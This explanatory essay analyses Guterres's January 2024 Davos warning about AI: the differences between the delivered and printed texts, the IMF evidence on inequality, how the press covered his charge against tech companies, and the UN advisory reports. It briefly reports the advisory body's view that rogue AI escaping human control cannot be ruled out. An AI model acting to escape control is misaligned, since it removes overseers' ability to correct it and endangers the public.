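# António Guterres's 2024 Davos address and its warning about artificial intelligence

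## The speech and its argument about AI

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave a special address to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, on 17 January 2024. He called climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) "serious, even existential threats", complained that AI was developing "without guard rails", and said the world did not yet have an effective strategy for either. Guterres did not define guard rails, but in AI policy the term usually means rules, tests and oversight that keep development within safe limits. Most of the address was about climate, war, debt, inequality and UN reform.

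The Forum is a Swiss foundation that brings heads of government and company executives together each January. Its 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 19 January under the theme "Rebuilding Trust" (World Economic Forum, 2024), and Guterres built his address around that phrase. He is a former prime minister of Portugal who had led the UN since 2017, and he leaves office at the end of 2026.

A Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, can bring threats to peace before the Security Council, and can convene meetings, appoint advisers and propose agreements. He cannot legislate or order a government or company to do anything, so he has to ask. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states vote, set up a scientific body on AI in 2025 "at Guterres' behest". States may also ignore him. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*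 (2026) describes a decade in which major powers "increasingly bypassed" the organisation.

The Davos speech exists in two versions. The UN's press office released the delivered text as SG/SM/22109, under the heading *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*. The Forum's website has a printed text, *Davos 2024* (2024), which appears to be the one Guterres's staff prepared in advance. The two texts differ in small ways, and some of the differences affect the argument.

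### The speech in order

Guterres opened by saying that the world faces grave threats from climate change and AI but seems powerless to act together, which he called a paradox. He spent the next few minutes on climate, discussing the melting glaciers of the Himalayas and Switzerland, the record heat of 2023, and a new advertising campaign by the American fossil fuel industry. He said the phase-out of fossil fuels was "essential and inevitable".

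Three sentences on AI followed. He then blamed geopolitical division for the lack of a strategy on either problem, recalled that rivals had managed to cooperate during the Cold War, and warned that states were now spending billions on better nuclear weapons. He next discussed the coming "multipolar" order, in which several powers compete, and what he called an epidemic of impunity in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and repeated his call for a ceasefire in Gaza. On the economy, he cited Oxfam on the fortunes of the world's five richest men and the World Bank on slow growth, and noted that more than half of the 75 poorest countries were in or near debt trouble.

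Guterres devoted the last third of the speech to remedies. He wanted to reform the Security Council and the financial institutions founded in the 1940s, and he pointed to a UN summit planned for September 2024. He also promoted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states were still negotiating. He returned to AI only after this, when he presented his requests to governments and companies and mentioned the Advisory Body, the panel of experts he had convened on the subject.

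The delivered text is about 1,420 words long. AI alone takes up 193 of them (14%), with 66 in the early warning and 127 in the later requests. Two passages that discuss AI and climate together bring the total to 263 words, a little over 18%. Climate alone takes up 197 words, almost the same as AI alone, and most of the speech is about other subjects.

### The argument about AI

Guterres argued that every new version of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, increases the risk of "serious unintended consequences". He said the technology could do a great deal for poor countries but is very likely to worsen inequality, and that some companies are already pursuing profit with "a clear disregard" for human rights, privacy and social impact. Governments, the media and business leaders discuss these issues "exhaustively", he said, yet no effective global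 strategy exists because geopolitical divisions keep countries from agreeing on global solutions. He called for stronger and more representative global institutions, with the UN in "a central convening role" on AI.

Guterres gave no example or evidence for the first step of his argument, and it is not obviously true as he put it. A new version of a system can make fewer mistakes than the last one while being more useful to a malicious user. The claim is easier to defend if it is about how much harm a system could do, which tends to grow with its abilities, than if it is about how often things go wrong.

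In a September 2023 interview, which the UN summarised as *UN Chief speaks on Ukraine, Artificial Intelligence, Climate Summit, #UNGA & more*, Guterres was already blaming the tensions around the war in Ukraine for inaction on climate and new technology. But if division prevents states from cooperating on AI, it should also prevent them from rebuilding the institutions through which they would cooperate. For instance, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States, China and Russia, can block a change to it. The closest the Davos speech comes to an answer is the example of the Cold War, when enemies agreed on measures that kept both of them safer.

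The printed text omits that passage, probably by accident. In the printed version, Guterres goes from the public's loss of faith in institutions to the complaint that "many of these systems have been eroded", and then straight to nuclear disarmament. The complaint makes sense only after a mention of arms control, which the delivered text includes.

### What the IMF had found about inequality

Guterres cited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for his claim about inequality. Three days earlier, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) had estimated in *Gen-AI*, an IMF staff study, that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, meaning that the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do. The figure was about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The economists thought that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might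 suffer, while AI could make workers in the other half more productive, so the estimates are not a forecast of unemployment.

To study inequality they built a model of a single country, the United Kingdom. They assumed that the economy adopts AI to its full potential and that the share of national income going to labour falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it had in Britain between 1980 and 2014. The results depend on how far AI helps well-paid workers instead of replacing them:

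- If AI helps them only a little, inequality in wages falls, because much of the work that AI displaces is at the top.
- If it helps them a great deal, low earners lose about 2% of their total income and the highest earners gain almost 8%.
- If it also brings a large rise in productivity, national output grows by 16% and everyone earns more, with the biggest gains still at the top.

Inequality of wealth increases in every case, since AI raises the return on capital and richer people own most of it.

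All of this concerns inequality within countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues did not simulate the gap between countries, and their estimates of exposure left out trade and other cross-border effects. But they warned that AI "could exacerbate" that gap because rich countries, though they have more jobs for AI to disrupt, also have the infrastructure and skills to profit from it. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, kept the same distinction in her blog post presenting the study, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024). She wrote that AI "could worsen inequality among nations", and she ended a separate discussion of incomes within countries with the sentence closest to what Guterres said: "In most scenarios, AI will likely worsen overall inequality."

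In the printed text, Guterres says that AI is "very likely to worsen inequality", which slightly strengthens that sentence. At the lectern he added "in the world". If he meant inequality inside many of the world's countries, the IMF's work supports him, though its modelling covered only one country. If he meant the gap between rich and poor countries, he presented a possibility as very likely. Many listeners would take him to mean this gap, and that reading fits his later plea to "bridge the digital divide". AI's effect on inequality within countries is also open to argument. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Georgieva repeated the 40% and 60% figures but suggested that professionals who earn more thanks to AI would spend more on local services, and so raise demand for low-wage work.

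### Climate and the Cold War as comparisons

Guterres said the world had no effective strategy "to deal with either" climate change or AI. On climate, governments had already created a scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1988 and a treaty, the UN Framework Convention, in 1992. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a temperature goal, and the Dubai meeting that Guterres mentioned in the speech was the treaty's 28th annual conference. AI had no worldwide treaty and no intergovernmental scientific body. Climate policy was failing because states did not do enough under agreements they had already made, while global AI policy had barely started. ChatGPT, which had drawn most governments' attention to the subject, had been released fourteen months earlier.

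So the word "strategy" covers two different shortages, and geopolitical division does not explain both equally well. States signed the climate treaties despite deep divisions, then kept burning fossil fuels, which Guterres partly blamed on the fossil fuel industry. For AI, novelty is at least as good an explanation as rivalry. AI also had no equivalent of a temperature target or a tonne of carbon dioxide to negotiate over. Some at Davos doubted that the two issues belonged together. *Davos 2024 Day 3* (Markovitz, 2024) quotes Jesper Brodin, the chief executive of IKEA, calling AI "minuscule" next to the economic shifts that climate change demands. Still, the comparison pointed to a scientific body as something AI lacked and could have. The UN has since created a Scientific Panel on AI, which Guterres called "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind in July 2026 (*Press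 Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

The Cold War comparison fits less well with the remedy he wanted. His examples, arms control and nuclear hotlines, were largely arrangements between two governments. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and abolished a class of shorter-range ones in 1987. Each side owned the weapons it was bargaining over, and satellites let each count many of the other's launchers. Most of the world joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but the two powers drafted its core together and it let them keep their arsenals. A few sentences later, Guterres called the Cold War "an era of two super-Powers" and contrasted it with a future with more major powers.

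Guterres himself said the private sector was "in the lead" on AI, so governments would have to bargain over systems that companies own and that are much harder to count than missiles. The precedent shows that hostile states can cooperate when both fear the same disaster, but it is better evidence for a deal between the United States and China than for an inclusive forum of 193 countries.

### The rules that existed in January 2024

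Guterres did not mention that governments had been unusually active on AI in the preceding three months. On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima process. The same day President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Two days later, at a British summit that Guterres also attended, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. In December negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on the AI Act, a law backed by heavy fines. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was close to finishing a treaty on AI, which the United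 States, Canada and Japan were also helping to negotiate.

The Bletchley declaration is the hardest of these to reconcile with his explanation, because the United States and China both signed it, agreeing on a description of the danger despite geopolitical division. But the declaration required nothing beyond further talks and shared research. The measures with legal force were narrower in reach. The executive order bound companies in one country, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Act was not yet law, and the Council of Europe's negotiators were still arguing over whether their treaty should cover private companies. The closest thing to a global text was a voluntary recommendation on the ethics of AI that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had adopted in 2021.

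The printed text's phrase "no effective global strategy" is therefore accurate if both adjectives are taken seriously, since the worldwide measures were not binding and binding rules covered only part of the world. In the speech as delivered, Guterres said the world did "not yet" have such a strategy, which describes January 2024 better because it allows for work in progress. Others at Davos that day also saw movement. Markovitz reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected national rules to converge, and that French President Emmanuel Macron wanted regulation to be global and not only European.

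### How Guterres restated the comparison

Guterres gave a sharper warning at Davos a year later. In the *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum* of January 2025, he recalled life under the threat of nuclear annihilation and said that, among existential threats, "nuclear is no longer alone". The two new threats were the climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of Artificial Intelligence". He had cited the Cold War in 2024 as an example of successful cooperation, but this time he used it to convey the size of the danger. He also gave AI a section of its own, which covered deception, labour markets and the battlefield as well as inequality. That September he cited past cooperation again, telling the Security Council that countries had dealt with dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s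 fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025).

On 16 September 2026, at a press conference before his last General Assembly, Guterres named "three existential threats". Two were again climate change and runaway AI, and the third was "the intolerable deepening of inequalities", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At Davos in 2024 he had presented inequality partly as an effect of AI, but now he listed it separately. Nearly half of his remarks concerned AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), compared with less than a fifth of the Davos speech.

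His proposals had also moved closer to the Cold War model. AsiaOne reports him saying that the countries with the most advanced AI should open contacts with one another, share information and agree on a few common guardrails, although he still wanted everybody to take part in an eventual summit. He warned that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses in development would not solve the problem, a view close to that of arms control negotiators on unilateral restraint. By 24 November, when he spoke to the Security Council again, he had added a different kind of nuclear precedent. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments hold their makers to account.

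## The accusation against technology companies and the reactions

The harshest sentence about AI in the speech was aimed at the companies that build it. The two texts word it differently.

| | Printed text | Delivered text |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | "Powerful tech companies" | "some powerful tech companies" |
| Charge | pursuing profits with "a reckless disregard" | pursuing profits with "a clear disregard" |
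| What they disregard | "human rights, personal privacy, and social impact" | the same |

In the printed text, Guterres makes a general claim about big technology firms, which a few well-behaved ones would weaken. Adding "some" means that two offenders are enough to make it true. The change from "reckless" to "clear" matters as much. "Reckless" implies that executives knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, while "clear" is a milder charge that only describes how plain the disregard is to an onlooker. Disregard that plain should be easy to illustrate, but Guterres went on to say "This is no secret" without giving an example. He named no company in either version.

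Guterres's charge was also narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It concerned rights, privacy and social impact, and he made it separately from his warning about existential threats. A company could work hard to keep its systems from helping anyone build a weapon and still be guilty of what he described.

### Where the two wordings came from

The UN's copies are the better guide to what he said aloud. The press release and *The Secretary General* (2024), published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, have the same accusation word for word. Both also keep a slip in his closing appeal, "I urge you to influence to prevent further damage", where the printed text has "use your influence". That slip is unlikely in a drafted speech, so whoever prepared the UN copies probably worked from what he said. The Forum's site has a video of the address, *Davos AM24*, without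 a transcript.

Press reports suggest that there was a longer advance text, although the printed text has no "as prepared for delivery" label. Malinga (2024), in *UN secretary-general warns of existential threats of AI*, written for the South African site ITWeb, quotes "reckless disregard" along with passages on the Cold War and the Global Digital Compact that the Forum's page lacks. In her version, Cold War arrangements promoted "stability and predictability", whereas Guterres mentioned only predictability when he spoke. The Guardian's report, reprinted by the Cork newspaper site Echo Live as *Big tech firms recklessly pursuing profits from AI, warns UN secretary general*, has him saying that the fossil fuel industry "has just launched" a new campaign, but neither published text has the sentence in that form.

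Most likely, UN staff gave reporters a full draft, the Forum posted a shortened copy of it, and Guterres departed from the draft when he spoke. One time stamp fits this account. In *UN Sec.-Gen.: AI development poses serious unforeseen risks* (2024), the Azerbaijani agency Report, relaying the Russian agency TASS, quoted him as saying that companies "recklessly disregard" rights. The article is stamped 10:47 on the day of the speech. That would be 7:47 a.m. in Davos if the stamp is in Baku time, but the page does not give a time zone.

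Most of his changes made the speech more cautious. He softened the accusation, attributed the news of the fossil fuel campaign to the media and limited it to the American industry, and changed "no effective global strategy" to "not yet". These changes look more like deliberate editing than a speaker losing his place. Neither Guterres nor his office seems to have explained them.

### How "reckless" became the headline

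In the Guardian's headline, companies are "recklessly pursuing profits from AI", while in the printed text of the address they are reckless about people's rights. The article's opening paragraph mentions only "the risks from the rapidly growing sector", and the harms Guterres meant appear further down. The Irish Examiner ran the same story under the same headline.

Other outlets rewrote the Guardian's report. Asia Financial's *UN Chief* credited the Guardian. International Business Times' *United Nations Chief Urges Swift Action to Safeguard Against Unchecked AI Growth* repeated "reckless disregard" and warned about "every breakthrough in generative AI", which is the Guardian's paraphrase. Guterres had said "every new iteration", a broader warning, since most new versions are not breakthroughs. *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024), from the Italian news agency ANSA,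 also used "reckless" the next day. Malinga's opening sentence went furthest, describing existential threats "posed by the reckless use" of AI by companies seeking profit. Guterres had applied "existential" to AI's runaway development and had not connected it to profits.

The wording Guterres delivered appeared in fewer headlines, even when reporters used it in their articles. Computer Weekly's *UN chief blasts AI companies for reckless pursuit of profit* quotes "a clear disregard" correctly, but drops "some" and puts "reckless" back in the title. *Big tech is racing for AI profits with no regard for impact*, from Pakistan's Dunya News, quotes the whole delivered sentence. Its headline is stronger than either version, because "no regard" rules out even a little regard. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, quoted him accurately and gave more space to the climate.

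Some coverage left the companies out of the headline or the story. Arab News' *Geopolitical rifts preventing world tackling key issues, UN chief tells Davos* (2024) led with the divisions between states, which better reflects the balance of the speech. The World Economic Forum (2024) attributed the risks to the technology rather than to any company, writing in its press release that Guterres was "flagging the risks that AI poses to human rights, personal privacy and societies". The Forum gets much of its income from large companies, including technology firms, so it had a reason to prefer gentler wording, though press officers soften language for many reasons.

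### Replies, and remarks that only looked like replies

No technology company appears to have answered the accusation in public. The Guardian's report includes a paragraph on what "tech companies say": that they are building systems to prevent malign uses and that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. This was already the industry's position, and neither The Guardian nor ITWeb, Computer Weekly or Dunya News quoted anyone responding to Guterres. Critics of the UN seem to have ignored the sentence too. Guterres had named no company, so none had to defend itself, and the word "some" allowed each to assume that he meant its competitors.

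Several well-known remarks about AI from that week can pass for replies when they appear beside the speech. The World Economic Forum's *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (2024), for example, collects quotations from ten leaders, with Guterres as one voice among them. But many of the remarks came first. On Tuesday 16 January, the day before he spoke:

- Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said the industry had learned to think about a technology's unintended consequences alongside its benefits, without waiting for the harm to appear.
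- Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, whose appearance that day the World Economic Forum (2024) recorded in its photographs, called AI a double-edged sword and said that people must control it.
- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe's competitiveness depended on businesses adopting AI, and wanted Europe to lead in using it responsibly.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that AI would need far more electricity than people expected, and that meeting the demand would take a breakthrough such as nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power and storage.

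Nadella's wording was close to Guterres's phrase about unintended consequences, but Nadella was describing a lesson the industry had already learned, while Guterres thought the risk was growing with each release. Altman's remark touched on the electricity that AI uses, which Guterres did not mention even though he discussed AI and climate together.

The nearest thing to a reply came from Altman at a technology panel on Thursday, the day after the speech, though he was not addressing Guterres. Computer Weekly reports him expressing "a lot of empathy for the general nervousness and discomfort" about companies like his. He argued for releasing AI step by step, so that institutions have time to work out rules and developers can correct course, and he said the industry had a duty to ask society what values and safety limits its systems should have. His argument bears on the accusation because,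 if harms are hard to foresee, a company that releases weaker systems first and watches what happens is being more careful than one that works in secret and releases a powerful system all at once.

One objection to gradual release is that the public finds out about the harms by suffering them. People whose data went into a model, or whose work it replaces, never agreed to take part in the feedback loop. Guterres made this objection himself in July 2026, saying in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that an experiment was being run on societies "without a plan and without consent". Gradual release addresses the lack of a plan better than the lack of consent.

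Campaigners also spoke about AI that week, though not in response to the speech. Common Dreams quotes Amnesty International on AI as a means of "societal control, mass surveillance, and discrimination". Most of the examples in its report involve governments, including police forces that try to predict crime and officials who use automated systems to look for benefit fraud or monitor migrants. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Guterres called on governments to regulate AI but did not mention that they were among those using it to violate rights.

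The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, raised a similar concern directly with technology companies. Axios' *"Extremely concerned"* (2024) reports that he visited Silicon Valley in February 2024 and told executives that preventing harm from their products was their job. He told them "You have already existing obligations", pointing to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011. The principles ask companies to look for ways their business might harm people's rights, to prevent or reduce that harm, and to report on what they did. By this standard, a company shows "disregard" for human rights if it does not look for possible harm, or looks and does nothing. Guterres could have cited the principles at Davos but did not. In June, Lazzaro (2024) described a UN paper listing ten human rights that generative AI might harm, with examples for each.

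### How well the evidence supported him

Guterres's accusation was strongest on privacy. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It found no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT, and no check to keep young children from using the service. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The speed of these changes suggests that the protections had been feasible before the launch. But because OpenAI changed its conduct when a regulator insisted, it is hard to accuse the company of total disregard for privacy.

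The case against Amazon involved more deliberate conduct. In May 2023 the US government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for years, failing to delete data when parents asked, and using the data it kept to improve its algorithms. Amazon disputed this but agreed to pay $25 million. Alexa was not a generative AI system at the time, but Guterres's accusation is not limited to generative AI, even though it follows two sentences on the subject. American and Canadian regulators had also opened investigations into OpenAI, and these were still under way when he spoke.

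The copyright cases are weaker support for the accusation. Three weeks before the speech, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training their systems on millions of its articles, and groups of authors and artists had brought similar suits against several companies. Copyright is not a privacy matter, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. More importantly, the companies said that American law allowed the copying, and no court had yet decided whether they were right. They could be wrong about the law without having ignored the people affected.

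Evidence about the other two harms was more scattered. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, work that OpenAI had contracted out to make ChatGPT less toxic. The labelling protected users but exposed the workers to disturbing material. In March 2023 Microsoft dissolved a team that helped its designers apply the company's AI principles, but it kept a separate office responsible for those principles. Social impact is the vaguest of the three harms. Dunya News listed job cuts at Google, Duolingo and other firms, but layoffs do not show that managers ignored their effects. It also reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told another panel on the day of the speech that AI would automate some tasks and help people with others.

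The companies could point to voluntary commitments that seven of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September. They agreed to test new systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, include outsiders in the testing, guard their models against theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Microsoft, Google and Meta had also published human rights policies. Companies indifferent to every consequence would probably not have taken this much trouble, even for appearances.

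But these commitments only partly address Guterres's charge. They include testing for bias and other effects on society, but on privacy the companies promised little more than research, and they said nothing about asking people before training on their data. The commitments about particular models covered only future ones more powerful than the best then available, while Guterres was talking about what companies were "already" doing. No regulator could punish a company for breaking the commitments.

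The accusation as Guterres delivered it is therefore supported on privacy, where regulators had found at least two powerful companies falling short. It is less well supported on human rights in general and almost impossible to test on social impact. This evidence is not enough to support the printed version, which called the industry reckless. Guterres would have needed to show that its leading companies knew of serious harms and went ahead anyway. The Amazon case came closest to showing this, but it concerned one company and one product.

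### The demand for accountability in 2026

By late 2026 Guterres was criticising the companies' power more than their attitudes. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he said power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He described the danger as "power without responsibility". He also cited warnings from leading AI developers, whose industry he had earlier accused of disregard, as a reason for governments to act. In September, while criticising voluntary pauses, he had said that slowing development would take "more than good intentions", as Xinhua reported.

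The next day he addressed a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, and much of his speech was about war. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes him telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", days after about 100 countries had failed in a push to negotiate a binding treaty on such weapons. Xinhua reports that he also warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons, said AI-driven falsehoods made peace harder to negotiate, and described an uncontrolled race driven by "commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry". This time he did mention the energy and water that data centres consume.

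He told the companies that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", and he wanted governments to hold AI's makers to the standard they apply in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. This position is easier to defend than the Davos accusation because it does not depend on anyone's motives, just as aircraft makers need a regulator's approval however careful they are.

Aviation and medicine suit his purpose well because in both, the maker has to show a regulator that a product is safe enough before selling it, and the regulator can withdraw it later. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and American regulators did not let it fly again for 20 months. Under similar rules, a company could not release a powerful AI system until someone outside the company was satisfied with the evidence that it was safe.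 Regulators would first have to decide what "safe enough" means for a general-purpose system with many uses. That is harder than for an aircraft, which has a fairly definite job and fails in ways engineers know a good deal about.

Nuclear energy is an awkward example for a speech about the companies that make a technology, because nuclear liability falls mainly on operators. Governments license reactors and inspect them closely, but under the main international conventions on nuclear accidents, the plant's operator pays for the damage and the company that built the reactor is generally exempt. Applied directly to AI, that rule would make a bank or hospital that runs an AI system liable for an accident and protect the developer. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, took the opposite view. She said yes when asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one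 of its agents, a system that acts on its own, hacked a Barbadian bank.

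## The UN advisory report behind the speech

Guterres's Advisory Body on AI, whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than four weeks before he spoke at Davos. Nearly everything he asked for on AI in the speech has a counterpart in that report.

### How the Advisory Body came about

Guterres proposed such a group in June 2020, before ChatGPT was released, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, and convened it three years later. According to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, an article from a civil society project on digital policy, he already intended in 2020 to include companies alongside governments, universities and campaign groups.

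At a press conference in June 2023 (published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He liked the IAEA's combination of expertise and limited regulatory powers, but acknowledged that "only Member States can create" such an agency. In July he told the Security Council (in a speech published as *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*) that a new board of advisers would report on the options for global AI governance by the end of the year.

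Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries. The UN had received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Artigas was then also leading the EU governments' side in the final negotiations over the AI Act.

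The United Nations' official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), includes two more members from leading AI companies: Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer of Microsoft. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, bring the number from technology companies to five. Most of the others were academics or public officials. A few were well-known critics of the industry, such as Abeba Birhane, who advised the Mozilla Foundation on holding AI developers accountable.

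In his launch remarks, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres said that members would serve "in their personal capacity". Murati, for example, did not speak for OpenAI, and what she signed did not bind the company. But she still worked there, so she had an interest in how governments treated it.

This makes the accusation at Davos a little awkward. If "some powerful tech companies" with "a clear disregard" for human rights included Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, Guterres was accusing the employer of one of his advisers; if not, he was excusing three of the companies that mattered most to generative AI. He could consult the industry and criticise it without contradiction, and he needed people who knew the systems from the inside. But the accusation seems to have been his own. David Kaye (2024) points out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory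 Body Interim Report* that the advisers complained that AI governance in many countries amounts to "self-policing". They thought this inadequate "even assuming the good faith" of those involved, so their argument did not require any company to have behaved badly.

### A "global governance deficit"

The members of the UN AI Advisory Body wrote their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in eight weeks. They agreed that the world had a "global governance deficit" on AI, meaning that a few companies in even fewer countries controlled the technology and collected most of the rewards, while the harms were spread unevenly and much of the world had no part in making the rules. They described the existing laws and voluntary schemes as a "patchwork". They called for governance with "equal participation of all member states", but conceded that the UN "holds no panacea".

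At Davos, Guterres blamed geopolitical division. The advisers also mentioned it, but they put more weight on exclusion. This difference affects the remedy, because giving every country a seat directly addresses exclusion but does not reconcile the United States and China.

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), later found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives, while seven countries, all G7 members, had joined every one. This result is partly due to the choice of initiatives. The sample included statements by the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot join, and left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions.

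The interim report has five guiding principles:

1. AI should be governed inclusively, for the benefit of all.
2. It must be governed in the public interest.
3. Rules for AI should develop together with rules for data, and with shared pools of data.
4. Governance must be "universal, networked and rooted in adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration", so that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside states.
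5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments.

The advisers then set out seven functions that international institutions should perform, with estimates of how long each would take to establish.

| Function | What it might involve | Time to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Expert reviews about every six months, similar to those of the UN's climate panel | 6–12 months |
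| 2. Make national rules compatible | A global framework grounded in international norms | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards and risk management frameworks | Links between national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI | Common arrangements for testing, data exchange and legal liability | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Pooled facilities like CERN, the European physics laboratory | 12–24 months |
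| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Incident reports, dispute resolution and "off-switches" | Over 36 months |
| 7. Hold AI's makers and users to agreed norms | Negotiated rules, then checks on compliance | 24–36 months for the rules, over 36 for the checks |

The list runs roughly from what the advisers called soft institutions to "hard" ones, a term they did not define. It seems to mean having authority over states and companies, but the order follows that meaning only loosely. Sharing computers obliges nobody to do anything, yet it ranks as harder than common safety standards. The press release for the report, the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), also made the top of the scale sound harder than it was. It listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions, but the advisers had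 written only that they "cannot rule out" a need for binding rules, and that non-binding ones could also play an important part.

Counted from publication, the report's timetable has states agreeing on norms between December 2025 and December 2026, with enforcement later. Even this schedule was optimistic, because states had been discussing autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, in Geneva since 2014 and by the end of 2023 had agreed only on non-binding principles. The timetable also puts emergency response among the last steps, although an emergency could happen at any time.

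### Existential risk and loss of control

Guterres used the word "existential" about AI more freely than his advisers did. The UN AI Advisory Body came closest in its account of Function 6, where it described easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and bots that spread harmful information, then added that "rogue AI escaping control and posing still larger risks cannot be ruled out". The body also used a phrase close to "cannot be ruled out" about binding rules, and it did not estimate the likelihood of either.

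Guterres's own language about AI risk had varied over the previous months. In June and July 2023 he mostly attributed talk of existential danger to the people building AI. In October, just before the Advisory Body started work, he set aside "a host of doomsday scenarios" and spoke about trust, social cohesion and democracy. By January he was using "existential" in his own voice, which he did not get from the interim report.

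Kaye thought the advisers had helped the debate by concentrating on discrimination, disinformation and surveillance instead of the end of civilisation. The UN AI Advisory Body polled 348 experts in May 2024 for its final report, and they had similar priorities. 78% were concerned or very concerned that damage to the reliability of information would become much worse, while fewer than half felt the same about AI systems acting in unintended ways on their own. But the question covered only the next 18 months, so someone who feared a catastrophe in ten years could have answered either way.

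### Matching the speech to the report

Each of the AI proposals in the delivered text has a recognisable source.

| Guterres at Davos | Interim report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A governance model that is "networked and adaptive" | Principle 4 | He dropped "universal" |
| Governments should work with companies on "risk management frameworks for current AI development" | Function 3, under which the UN would help states to align their frameworks | Alignment between countries disappeared |
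| They should also work on "monitoring and mitigating future harms" | Function 6, which calls for a global capacity to monitor, report and respond | The global capacity and the emergency response disappeared |
| "a systematic effort to increase access to AI" for developing economies | Principle 1 on inclusion, and Function 5 on sharing talent, computing power and data | He kept the aim but gave no mechanism |

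A risk management framework is a set procedure for identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of a technology. The advisers wanted countries to coordinate their frameworks because separate ones would leave gaps. In the speech, Guterres called instead for governments to work with technology companies. That is practical advice for the United States or the European Union, but a country with a small market and no large AI company has little bargaining power with those companies. Guterres addressed international coordination mainly through his general call for the UN to have "a central convening role".

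He also left out both ends of the scale, binding norms and a scientific panel. The first omission is understandable, since he was asking executives for their "full engagement" and his advisers had not committed themselves to binding norms either. The second is harder to explain. A scientific panel was among the quickest items on the timetable, threatened no company's business, and suited his comparison with climate change. He had named the UN's climate panel as a possible model the previous July. Perhaps he had no room for it, since he gave AI so little of the speech.

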